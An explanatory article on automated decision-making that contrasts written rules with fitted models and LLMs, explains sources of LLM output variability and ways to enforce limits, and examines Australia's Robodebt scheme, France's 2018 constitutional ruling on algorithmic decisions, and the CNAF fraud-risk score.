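# Rules, Statistical Models and Enforceable Limits in High-Stakes Automated Decisions

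## Rules, learned models and the kinds of guarantee

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that a person would otherwise make, such as whether to grant a benefit or a loan, or which way an aircraft should turn to avoid another. Some of this software applies rules that people wrote in advance, and some applies a statistical model, which is a function with parameters fitted to past data. Large language models (LLMs) are statistical models that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The people responsible for automated decisions usually want limits on them, for instance that no loan goes to someone who cannot afford it. How firm such a limit can be depends on the kind of system and on how the limit is enforced.

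The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes three forms of automation. An agency can translate its existing rules into software. It can fit a model that imitates the informal judgements of its staff, as essay-grading software imitates teachers. Or it can search past data for patterns that predict an outcome, such as repayment, and base its decisions on those predictions. Loans are a convenient example because lenders have reason to use both written rules and predictions.

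### One loan, decided two ways

Suppose a lender has a written rule to refuse a loan if monthly loan repayments would exceed 40% of the applicant's monthly income. Anna earns 3,000 a month and would repay 1,150, which is 38.3% of her income, so she gets the loan. Ben also earns 3,000 but would repay 1,250, or 41.7%, so the lender refuses him. Anyone who has the rule and these figures can work out the same two answers by hand.

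Now the lender replaces the rule with a fitted model. It collects the records of past borrowers, including who defaulted (stopped repaying), and a fitting procedure picks the parameters that best match the records. Say the result is the following, with numbers invented for the illustration:

score = −4 + 5 × (repayments ÷ income) + 0.8 × (missed payments in the past two years)

probability of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

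The lender refuses anyone whose probability of default is above a cut-off of 15%. Anna has missed one payment, which gives her a score of −1.28 and a probability of 21.7%, so the lender now refuses her. Ben has missed none, and his probability is 12.8%, so he gets his loan. The two systems disagree about both applicants. The fitted parameters give one missed payment the same weight as an extra 16 percentage points of income going on repayments (0.8 ÷ 5 = 0.16), although nobody at the lender decided that they should.

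The cut-off applied to a model's score is still a written rule. SE-ML's *Separate Deterministic and Probabilistic Concerns*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices for machine learning, recommends that the model supply the score and that ordinary code with visible parameters apply the threshold and the business rules. So a lender with a fitted model may well have a good deal of rule-based software around it.

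### Three meanings of "deterministic"

People tend to call the 40% rule deterministic and the fitted model probabilistic. The word "deterministic" runs together three properties that can come apart.

One kind of guarantee is repeatability, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. The fitted formula is as repeatable as the written rule. Its output is a probability, but nothing in the calculation is random, so Ben's file will give 12.8% next year, just as it does today.

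Another is human authorship. SE-ML uses the word roughly this way, listing rules, formulas and look-up tables as deterministic and machine learning as a source of randomness. On that usage the fitted formula does not qualify, even though a computer executes it just as it would a formula someone typed in.

People also call a system "deterministic" when someone can predict what it will do on cases nobody has tried. The 40% rule is completely predictable in this sense, and the three-parameter formula is mostly predictable. A neural network with millions of parameters (a statistical model built from many layers of simple arithmetic) is mostly unpredictable, and a benefits code with thousands of interacting clauses might be too, even though people wrote every clause.

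*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026) describes a network that takes twelve numbers about a student, together with a target and a time step, scores five possible actions (such as a call from a tutor, a reminder or no action) and picks the highest. Its parameters came from data, but it always picks the same action for a given input, so Atkinson calls it deterministic. The design is his own company's, and he defined the reference answers himself, so its accuracy figures deserve some caution. Those concerns don't affect its repeatability, which follows from the arithmetic.

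Repeatability matters because two identical applicants should get the same answer, but it is a weak property. The chapter on legitimacy uses a distinction from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman between decisions that are arbitrary because they are inconsistent and decisions that are arbitrary because no good reason supports them. A coach who always picks the track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers is consistent, but the choice is arbitrary in the second sense.

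### Why a language model gives different answers

An LLM is also a network with fixed parameters once training ends. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on variability in AI systems, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out that if the input and numerical conditions are also fixed, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary through a set sequence of multiplications, additions and similar operations. Randomness enters afterwards, when a separate step called the decoder picks one token.

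Their worked example is a customer-service system with four candidates for the next token: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, deny the request. The network gives them scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A function called softmax turns scores z into probabilities p:

p_i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j ÷ T)

T is the temperature, a setting the operator chooses. At T = 1 the probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. A greedy decoder always takes the top candidate, so it always looks up the order. A sampling decoder draws at random according to the probabilities, so at T = 1 it chooses a different action about 36% of the time. Raising T to 2 increases the chance of a denial from 1.9% to 7.9%, and lowering T to 0.5 cuts it to 0.1%. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, so the same starting seed gives the same draws.

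LLMs on commercial servers often give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting that selects greedy decoding in most systems and so should make the output repeatable. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explained why in "Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference", published on the lab's research blog, *Connectionism*, in September 2025. They ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero through a model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different completions, according to Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) in *LLM Output Drift*.

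Part of the cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. A summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's developer forum gives an example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The original post, which Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, mainly attributes the problem to server load, whereas many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. A server groups many users' requests into batches, whose size depends on how busy it is. The low-level routines split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, which shifts the scores very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one is chosen, and all the later text then follows from a different word.

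The lab rewrote those routines so that the order of addition stays the same whatever the batch size. Khatchadourian and Franco report that this made the output exactly reproducible. The developers of SGLang, a widely available program for running LLMs on servers, built the same idea into their software, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports their test results for a much smaller model. Over 50 trials per test, the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs, while the repeatable mode gave only one in every test. With a fixed seed, the repeatable mode can also stay repeatable at temperatures above zero.

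LMSYS measured an average slowdown of about 34% in this mode, compared with 61.5% for the lab's first version, and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request that needs a repeatable answer can force the whole batch through the slower routines, which cut throughput by 56% in its test. *CoRun* (2026) tries to avoid the slower routines by scheduling requests so that ordinary ones give stable results. Results can also vary without batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) deals with servers that reuse stored work from an earlier prompt with the same opening, which changes the arithmetic even when each request runs alone. Making an LLM repeatable therefore takes engineering work and can slow the service, and most operators of public services have had little reason to accept that.

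An LLM that looks up data can also give different outputs simply because the data changed. Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing the random seed does not prevent a database row from changing between two runs. The input is then different, so a different output does not violate a guarantee of repeatability.

Khatchadourian and Franco, who work at IBM, ran five models on financial tasks at temperature zero, with 16 runs per condition. Two small models, one of them IBM's, produced identical text every time, while a model with 120 billion parameters did so in only 12.5% of runs. The researchers counted any change of wording as a difference, but different wording need not mean a different decision, and a lender would care much more about approvals that turn into refusals.

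*Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* reports a test in which several LLMs were each given the same description of a hospital patient five times. Individual models changed their advice in up to 40% of their answers. That figure is the top of the range and applies to hard cases, because the researchers deliberately chose four decisions on which doctors also differ.

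One would expect these changes in hard cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a model that returns a verdict with a probability, asking it five times whether each answer met a grading criterion. On one set of answers, about 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, all in cases whose average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 cut-off. In the loan example, the decision for an applicant at 14.9% or 15.1% could change in the same way if the lender's calculation varied even slightly between runs. Averaging several results would make the answer more stable, but it wouldn't remove a consistent error. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that LLMs gave essays consistent scores that were wrong in a direction specific to each model.

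### Ways to impose a limit

Suppose the lender keeps its fitted model but wants to restore the old rule as a limit, so that it approves no loan when repayments exceed 40% of income. It may want a hard constraint, which no output may violate, or settle for a soft constraint, which the model is rewarded for meeting during training but may still violate. The lender can impose the limit in four common ways, and a statistical guarantee measures how well the system keeps to it.

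| Method | What the lender does | What it gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training penalty | Adds a cost during fitting for every past case above 40% that the model would approve | Fewer violations, with no promise about any one decision |
| Construction | Removes "approve" from the possible outputs whenever the ratio is above 40% | A system that cannot produce a violation |
| Runtime monitor | Runs a separate program that checks each approval and blocks it if the ratio is above 40% | No violation gets through, provided every decision passes the monitor |
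| Proof over all inputs | Shows mathematically that the fixed model refuses every applicant above 40% | No violation for any input in the stated range, until someone changes the model |
| Statistical guarantee | Counts violations in a sample and calculates a bound | Violations below a stated rate, with a stated confidence, for cases like those in the sample |

Guarantees by construction are easiest to see with an LLM. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used one to decide mortgage applications. It set the score of every token except "A" (approve) and "B" (deny) to minus infinity before the model chose a token. Softmax turns minus infinity into a probability of exactly zero, so the model could only answer "A" or "B". Which letter it produced still depended entirely on the fitted parameters. A lender could also mask "A" whenever the ratio is above 40%. With simpler credit models, lenders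 can restrict the shape of the function so that a higher income never counts against an applicant.

A monitor leaves the model unchanged and screens its outputs before they take effect. *Grounded Inference* (O'Neill, 2026) proposes one for LLMs that checks each output against a fixed schema and blocks any that fail. It allows a set number of retries (for example, three), then stops and hands the case to a person. The monitor can use only the information it has received so far, which restricts the kinds of limit it can enforce.

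Many operators of LLMs write the limit into the prompt, an approach not included in the table. O'Neill objects that a prompt shifts the probabilities of the next token but doesn't command the model. In a small example from Atkinson's study, an LLM recommended action for 73% of students at a point where his reference rule called for action in about 30% of cases. When he wrote a prompt to counteract this, the model recommended action too seldom. This was only one model and one prompt, and a better prompt might have brought the model closer to the reference rule, but it would still have been a soft constraint.

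For the loan formula, a two-line proof covers all inputs. Nobody can have fewer than zero missed payments, so anyone whose ratio is above 40% has a score above −4 + 5 × 0.4 = −2. Their probability of default is therefore above 1 ÷ (1 + e²), or 11.9%. This means the limit holds for every possible applicant if the cut-off is 11%. It fails at 15%, where Ben, with a ratio of 41.7% and a 12.8% probability of default, is a counterexample. The lower cut-off also loses the lender some business, because it refuses someone with Anna's income and repayments but a clean record, whose probability of default is 11.1%.

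Nobody can do this by hand for a large network. One approach uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. The lender would encode the network as such conditions and use the solver to search for an applicant with a ratio above 40% and a probability below the cut-off. The proof is complete if the solver establishes that no such applicant can exist.

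The statistical guarantee needs only test cases. Suppose the lender draws 3,000 applications at random from those above 40%, runs a complicated model on them, and finds no approvals. If the true violation rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the lender can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. A rate just below 0.1% would still mean nearly 100 violations in 100,000 such applications, and the calculation does not identify which ones.

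The 0.1% bound also assumes that future applicants resemble the sample. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. For example, the lender might start taking self-employed applicants, or interest rates might double. The model would keep the same parameters and remain just as repeatable, but the bound would no longer be justified. A mask, a monitor or a proof would still work, because none of them relies on how common each kind of applicant is. However, they protect only the 40% limit, so the model's estimates of who will default can go badly wrong in a recession while every decision stays inside the limit.

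### What a limit is about

The 40% limit applies to each decision separately, but other limits apply to many decisions together. A regulator might require that, among applicants who would have repaid, the lender refuses the same share of men as of women. No single refusal can break this population constraint, so a monitor that checks one case at a time can't enforce it. Someone has to keep a tally across cases, which is difficult here because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

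Limits also differ in whether they concern the system's output or events in the world. A lender can enforce "never approve above 40%" because it controls the output. No mask or proof about the model can guarantee "never lend to someone who will default", because a borrower can lose her job a month after the approval. The lender can only estimate how likely a default is.

Even a limit on the output has to be written as a specification, an exact statement of the constraint that a machine can check. The lender wants to avoid loans whose repayments take more than 40% of a person's income, but the program reads the income declared on the form. An applicant who earns 3,000, declares 4,000 and would repay 1,500 appears in the system at 37.5%, when the real figure is 50%. Approving the loan satisfies the specification, so a monitor would allow it, and a proof that the system never approves repayments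 above 40% of declared income would still be correct. The difference between what the specification requires and what people wanted is called the specification gap.

The gap can hurt the applicant as easily as the lender. The chapter on legitimacy describes an applicant whose credit file contains an error. A loan officer could listen to the explanation, but an online form may have no field for it. The chapter also describes a system for deciding who qualified for a state-provided caregiver. One question was about foot problems, and an assessor recorded that a person had none because the person was an amputee.

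Ordinary programming errors are a separate problem and can be just as serious. British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over some twenty years on evidence from faulty accounting software. That software departed from its specification, and testing or proof can in principle catch such errors by comparing the program with the specification. Neither would reveal that a declared income is false, which someone has to check by asking for evidence such as a payslip.

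## Robodebt in Australia, a fixed rule that produced unlawful debts

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated system that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Officials wrote the rule in advance, and computers applied the same arithmetic to everyone. The government later admitted that debts based only on this arithmetic had no proper legal basis. By then it had claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and collected about 751 million from about 381,000 of them. These figures come from Murphy (2021), *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judgment approving the first settlement of a class action over the scheme.

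### How the scheme raised a debt

The benefits in question depended on a person's income in each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings every two weeks to Centrelink, the government's benefits service, and could receive less in a fortnight when they earned more. The tax office separately held a figure for what each person had earned from employers over the year. Robodebt used the yearly figure to test the fortnightly reports. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, sets out the steps:

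1. The system took the person's employment income for the year from tax records.
2. It divided that income evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year, a method known as income averaging.
3. It compared the averaged figure with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. Where the averaged figure was higher, it invited the person to show that the original report was right.
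5. If the person did not, it recalculated the benefit from the averaged figure and demanded the difference.

In Murphy's slightly different description, earnings were divided equally among the fortnights in the relevant period of employment, which could be shorter than a year. The same problem arose whenever earnings varied within that period.

People who ignored the letter or couldn't find old payslips could end up with a debt. The scheme covered tax years as far back as 2010–11, and people often had great trouble getting payslips, bank statements or letters from former employers. The government could take the money from tax refunds, bank accounts or future benefits, and it also used private debt collectors. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, published the criticism that the system had shifted the burden of proof from Centrelink to the recipient. The department had used averaging before Robodebt,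 but fairly rarely and usually with the recipient's agreement.

### One yearly total, three different debts

An invented benefit, much simpler than the real ones, shows where the error comes from. It pays 500 dollars a fortnight, minus half of any earnings above 150 dollars in that fortnight, and never goes below zero. Mia has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year. She claims the benefit, truthfully reports that she earned nothing, and receives 13 × 500 = 6,500 dollars, all of which she is entitled to. She then finds a job that pays 2,000 dollars a fortnight and stops claiming.

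Her tax record shows earnings of 26,000 dollars for the year, which averages to 1,000 a fortnight. At that level, her benefit would be 500 − ½ × (1,000 − 150) = 75 dollars a fortnight. The system calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by 425 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work and sends her a demand for 5,525 dollars.

Dan and Lee, like Mia, each earned 26,000 over the year, claimed for the same 13 fortnights and reported no earnings. Dan had a steady job all year, while Lee worked only during the fortnights he was claiming.

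| Person | Real earnings per fortnight while claiming | Real earnings per fortnight in the rest of the year | True overpayment | Debt from averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mia | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 5,525 |
| Dan | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,525 | 5,525 |
| Lee | 2,000 | 0 | 6,500 | 5,525 |

Averaging gives the right answer for Dan, whose earnings were constant, but it charges Mia for a debt she doesn't owe and undercharges Lee by 975 dollars. No formula using only the yearly total and the fortnightly reports could fix this, because those are identical for all three.

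The calculation also ignores the fortnights when Mia claimed nothing. If the system credited her with 75 dollars for each of those, as the averaged figure implies, she would still appear to owe 5,525 − 975 = 4,550 dollars. Her benefit had already reached zero at her real earnings of 2,000 dollars, so much of her pay could not reduce it further, but averaging moves that income into fortnights where it does reduce her benefit.

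Uneven earnings are common among people who need benefits. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who wrote a report on averaging for the later public inquiry, gives the example of students. Their academic year does not match the tax year, so a student's wages and benefits can easily fall in different parts of the same tax year. Murphy thought it should have been obvious to senior officials and the responsible minister that many recipients have casual or intermittent work.

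### The checks that failed

The limit on the scheme was the Social Security Act 1991, which required officials to look at income fortnight by fortnight. The software did not test the averaging rule against the Act. That task fell to lawyers, ministers, tribunals and an ombudsman, several of whom noticed the problem well before the scheme ended.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to demand evidence, reported on 7 July 2023. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes its account of how the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. By early March the proposal for cabinet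 said no new legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 cases. The government did not change the scheme in response or appeal to a court, which could have settled the legal question. In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

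In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the legislation. On 27 November 2019, in the test case *Amato v Commonwealth*, the government accepted a court declaration that the debt was invalid because the information behind it could not have satisfied a decision-maker that the person owed that amount.

The Royal Commission found that the scheme had not followed the Act's method of calculating income, that its results were frequently inaccurate, and that its demands had caused suffering to recipients and their families. A debt based only on averaging was unlawful even when the amount happened to be right, as it was for Dan, because nobody had evidence that his earnings were steady.

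### Refunds, compensation and sanctions

In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund money collected on averaged debts, and in July it said it would reduce the unpaid ones to zero. It had returned 707.9 million dollars by the time of the first class-action settlement, which added 112 million including legal costs. When Murphy approved that settlement in June 2021, he saw little evidence that ministers or officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a massive blunder was the more likely explanation.

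The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. The claimants used them to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a new settlement of up to 548.5 million dollars, on top of the earlier 112 million. Up to 475 million of this is for compensation, including a 35 million commission for the company that funded part of the litigation. People who had repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed 1,750 dollars or ask for an individual assessment of their losses. The settlement also covers some people who developed a psychiatric illness after a debt claim contributed to the death of someone close to them. Beach considered the case about the officials' knowledge especially strong for the period from 2017, but because the case settled, no court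 has decided it.

Individual sanctions have been limited. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission published its finding that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including Morrison. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions made to it could not be used in a criminal trial.

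The Royal Commission also recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under this framework, agencies would explain in plain language how a system works, give people a clear way to seek review, and make the business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The Commission separately recommended a body that could audit such systems. The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 covers a small part of this. From 10 December 2026, it requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when computer programs use personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people. It does not require them to publish the programs' rules.

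### What the fixed rule made possible

Given the same records, Robodebt would produce the same debt every time. Critics complained that the letters didn't explain the calculation, but anyone with the rule and the records could rework it by hand. This made it possible to correct the errors in bulk. The court declared in 2021 that a debt decision was invalid if it met four conditions:

- the benefit depended on fortnightly income
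- officials assumed that the person had earned more in a fortnight than he or she reported
- they relied only on tax data, with no evidence that the person had steady earnings or other support for the assumption
- they got the fortnightly figure by averaging a longer period

One declaration could therefore cover hundreds of thousands of decisions. If the system had given different answers to identical cases, investigators would also have needed a record of each run. Being able to explain a decision in this way is one reason for a legal preference for rules fixed in advance. A 2018 French ruling illustrates that preference.

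Tracing the errors still took a lot of work. The class action had about 648,000 members, and neither side understood until June 2020 that the members' debts were of several kinds. Some people had sent in payslips after receiving a letter, and Centrelink had used those to calculate a new debt, which could be valid even though the letter was based on averaging. The government had to sort all the members into categories, and an accounting firm checked the results.

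Robodebt applied the same rule every time, so anyone with uneven earnings and no payslips was at risk of the same mistake. A successful appeal to the tribunal corrected one person's debt, but the system kept applying the rule to everyone else. A fitted model can also repeat a mistake against the same kind of person, and Amsterdam later tested its welfare screening model for unequal treatment of groups.

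### Writing the law as code

One advantage of rule-based systems is that a written rule can be compared with the statute before anyone uses it, which is much harder with a fitted model. The four conditions in the court's declaration could also have served as a runtime monitor. A short program could have stopped every debt that relied on averaged tax data unless the file also contained evidence of steady earnings. A person might still have had to judge whether a document was good enough evidence, but the program could easily have caught the files that contained none.

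A more ambitious approach is to write the statute itself as a program. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko designed the programming language Catala for this purpose and described it in *Catala: A Programming Language for the Law* (2021). The programmer copies the legal text into the file and writes the matching code directly beneath each article, so a lawyer can check one against the other. When an article changes, the programmer can see which lines to revise.

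Statutes often state a general rule in one place and exceptions to it somewhere else. Most programming languages force the programmer to merge these into one long chain of conditions, which soon stops resembling the law. Catala keeps them apart. For each quantity, the program first looks at the exceptions:

- If exactly one applies, it uses that one.
- If none applies, it uses the general rule, provided that the rule's own condition is met.
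- If two apply and the law gives neither priority, it stops and reports a conflict.

In the invented benefit, the general rule pays 500 dollars, and the reduction for earnings above 150 dollars is an exception. If parliament added a second exception that pays carers 600 dollars, without saying what happens to a carer who earns 400, an ordinary program would give whichever answer its author coded first. The Catala program would report a conflict for that carer, and someone would have to ask a lawyer which exception parliament meant to prevail.

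The designers tried the language on French family benefits and compared their program with the official online simulator, which tells families what they can expect to receive. The results agreed on the cases they could test. The simulator's website did not cover children in the care of social services, so the designers also read its public source code and found a fault. French law sets an income cap for these benefits but exempts families with one child in the overseas territories. The code left out that exemption, and the simulator's maintainers added it after the designers reported the fault. The simulator is separate from the software that makes the payments, so the fault did not necessarily cause anyone to be underpaid.

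Merigoux later worked with Marie Alauzen and Lilya Slimani on the French housing benefit, again using Catala. Their article *Rules, Computation and Politics* (2023) examines the choices programmers make, often unnoticed, when they turn the legal text into a calculation. A language like Catala makes these choices easier to see, but people still have to decide whether each choice is right.

Catala might have made Robodebt harder to build, because a programmer who wanted to divide the year's income by 26 would have found no article of the Act to place above that line of code. However, government lawyers had seen in 2014, by reading the Act, that the scheme conflicted with it, and the scheme went ahead because officials left the lawyers' advice out of the cabinet proposal. Even a program that followed the Act correctly would have accepted a wrong earnings figure, just as the lender's 40% check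 accepts a falsely declared income.

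## France's 2018 ruling on decisions made solely by algorithm

A group of senators asked France's Constitutional Council, the Conseil constitutionnel, to review a data-protection law before it took effect. Article 21 of the law let public agencies make decisions about individuals solely by algorithm. In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* of 12 June 2018, the Council upheld the article but read it as covering only algorithms that follow rules the agency has defined in advance (paragraphs 65 to 72).

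### The senators' objection

The senators were most worried about self-learning algorithms, which can revise the rules they apply. They argued that an agency using one would not know the rules behind its own decisions, so nobody could ensure that those rules complied with the law. They thought the government would be handing software the power to make regulations, which the constitution gives to the prime minister. They added that the state has to publish its regulations, which it can't do if nobody can tell in advance what the rules will be. They also objected to fully automated decisions of any kind, because the agency would give up its own judgement of each person's situation.

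Much of this rests on an old rule-of-law argument that people should be able to find out the rules before they act, and that the same rules should bind officials and guide the courts that review their decisions. Someone on benefits who is offered a month's work needs to know how the wages will affect her payments. If the formula could change without warning, neither she nor an official could work that out in advance, and a judge would struggle to say whether the agency had broken its own rule.

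One weakness of the argument is that a fitted model with fixed parameters might well be more predictable than the official it replaces. Statutes are full of terms such as "reasonable" and "serious hardship", and nobody can predict exactly how an official will apply them. But an official can be asked for reasons that refer to the law, and a court can reject those reasons, whereas a model's parameters only record what matched past data. Knowing a rule in advance also doesn't make it lawful. Australia's Robodebt formula was unlawful even though officials had fixed it before they sent the first letter.

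### What the Council required

In paragraph 69, the Conseil constitutionnel answered the objection about handing over power. It held that when an agency assesses a person's situation by algorithm alone, the article requires it to follow rules and criteria that the controller has defined in advance. The controller is the organisation responsible for the processing, which here is the agency. The article does not let the agency act without a legal basis or apply any rules other than the law in force.

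Paragraph 70 sets out three conditions for relying on an algorithm alone:

- The decision must state that the agency took it on the basis of an algorithm, and the agency must explain the algorithm's main features to the person on request.
- The person must be able to appeal to the administration, and whoever handles the appeal may not rely only on the algorithm.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, meaning data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, genetics, biometrics, health, sex life or sexual orientation.

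French law allows agencies to withhold some documents, for example to help fight fraud. Under the first condition, however, an agency may not use an algorithm as the sole basis for a decision about anyone if it cannot explain how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret.

In paragraph 71, the Council adds that the controller must keep control of the algorithm and any changes to it, to be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm in their case. The Council concluded that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's control and validation.

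Courts and appeal officers enforce these limits from outside the software, usually after someone complains, whereas a mask or a runtime monitor works inside it. The Défenseur des droits, the independent French authority that defends the rights of people who use public services, reports in *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024) that few such complaints had arrived. People contest the outcome of a decision more often than the process, because they can't directly see that a computer was involved.

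### Three systems under the ruling

A written formula can easily comply with the ruling. The French tax authority uses one to calculate income tax, and it can show a taxpayer every step. The formula must still match the statute. A tax office that averaged people's income without legal authority would fail the test in paragraph 69, even if it explained the calculation clearly.

A model that keeps learning is just as easy to classify. Suppose a public agency offers small loans using the invented formula that gave Ben a 12.8% probability of default, below the 15% cut-off. The software refits the formula every night on the latest repayments. One night the constant changes from −4 to −3.8, which raises Ben's probability to 15.2%, so the agency refuses him although nothing in his file has changed. If nobody at the agency checked and approved the new constant first, paragraph 71 bars the agency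 from basing that decision solely on the system.

The same paragraph leaves room for an agency to retrain its model periodically and approve each new version before use. The Council did not say how thorough that approval must be. An official who approves every nightly update after glancing at one accuracy figure might claim to have validated it, but the agency would then have trouble explaining what had changed for Ben.

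A model that the agency trains, tests and then freezes is a harder case. It cannot revise its own rules, so the bar in paragraph 71 does not apply. It is less clear whether the agency has "defined" rules that a fitting procedure found, but it has probably done enough if it examines the fitted model and adopts it. Paragraph 71 allows an algorithm to revise its own rules if the controller validates the revisions, which would make little sense if only rules written by hand counted.

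The duty to explain may still rule out a network with millions of parameters. With the three-parameter loan formula, the agency could tell Anna that her repayments added 1.92 to her score, that her missed payment added 0.8, and that she would have been accepted with a clean record. That explanation is detailed, and she can follow it. With the network, the agency could print every multiplication, but no applicant could follow them. It could instead list the factors that seemed to matter most, but that would only approximate what the network did. The Council gave no example of a sufficient explanation, so it is unclear whether either would be enough.

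The Défenseur des droits warns that even the designers of learning algorithms, including frozen ones, can no longer understand the logic of the results. Where that is true, freezing a model does not solve the problem, because nobody could explain its rules before it was frozen.

A frozen model could also conflict with paragraph 69. If a statute gives a housing grant to everyone who earns less than 1,500 euros a month, a model that predicts eligibility from age and job history applies criteria that the statute does not contain, and a perfect explanation of the model would only make that clearer. Prediction fits better where the law makes eligibility depend on a likely outcome, for example by reserving a loan for people who are likely to repay it.

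### The family-benefit score

The best-known French dispute over a public algorithm concerns a frozen model that the ruling may not cover. CNAF, the national family-benefits fund, pays over 108 billion euros a year to 13.8 million households. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), published by La Quadrature du Net, the digital-rights group leading a legal challenge, reports that CNAF analyses the data of more than 32 million people every month and calculates over 13 million risk scores. A high score marks a file as likely to contain a large overpayment. LeBigData's *CAF : on sait enfin comment marche l'algorithme de contrôle du RSA* (2026) reports that the current score is a logistic regression, the same type of formula as in the loan example.

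An inspector then decides whether to open a check. CNAF (2026) therefore describes the score as a decision aid, which would mean that no decision rests solely on an algorithm. But according to the minutes in CNAF (2025), a working group of the fund's own ethics committee saw a real risk that the score would count as an automated decision, even with a person involved, if it largely determines the result. The EU's highest court had taken a similar view of credit scores in its SCHUFA judgment.

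If French courts agreed, the conditions in paragraph 70 would matter a good deal. Bastien Le Querrec, a lawyer at the campaign group La Quadrature du Net, says in an interview in Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF* that CNAF refused to release its source code, arguing that this would harm the fight against fraud. In December 2022 the commission on access to administrative documents accepted this argument for the version then in use, but held that CNAF should release older ones. If the same concern had also prevented CNAF from explaining how the score worked, paragraph 70 would have barred decisions based solely on the score. Le Querrec adds that the older versions singled out people on a disability benefit, which might count as processing health data.

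CNAF has since become much more open, and on 15 January 2026 it published the full code of a new version, including the variables and their weights, according to Clubic's *La CAF révèle enfin comment fonctionne l'algorithme qui déclenche les contrôles* (2026). The new score leaves out nationality, sex, precise address and the results of earlier checks. It combines two fitted formulas, because the fund began pre-filling claimants' income declarations in March 2025 and the older formula no longer suited the new data. CNAF (2025) plans to weight each formula in proportion to the months it covers, until it drops the older one in March 2027. Staff build and release each version, so the score does not revise its own rules.

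None of this settles whether the selection is fair. According to figures from the fund, which Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l'IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d'emploi* takes from La Quadrature du Net, recipients of the minimum income accounted for 13% of claimants in 2024 but 51% of the checks that the score triggered, making them about seven times as likely as other claimants to face such a check. The figures predate the new version, and large overpayments may be more common among people whose benefit follows their changing income. Still, an algorithm could meet every condition in the 2018 ruling and produce the same imbalance, because the conditions concern single decisions and limiting the imbalance would require a population constraint.

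The legal challenge is mainly about this imbalance and the use of personal data. In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the fund's refusal to withdraw the score. Ten more joined in January 2026. The Défenseur des droits also gave an opinion, which is unpublished. Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations* quotes it as finding that the score seems to lead to excessive checks on the poorest people and that there appears to be a presumption of indirect discrimination. The organisations expected a hearing in spring 2026, but as of early October the court does not appear to have published a judgment.

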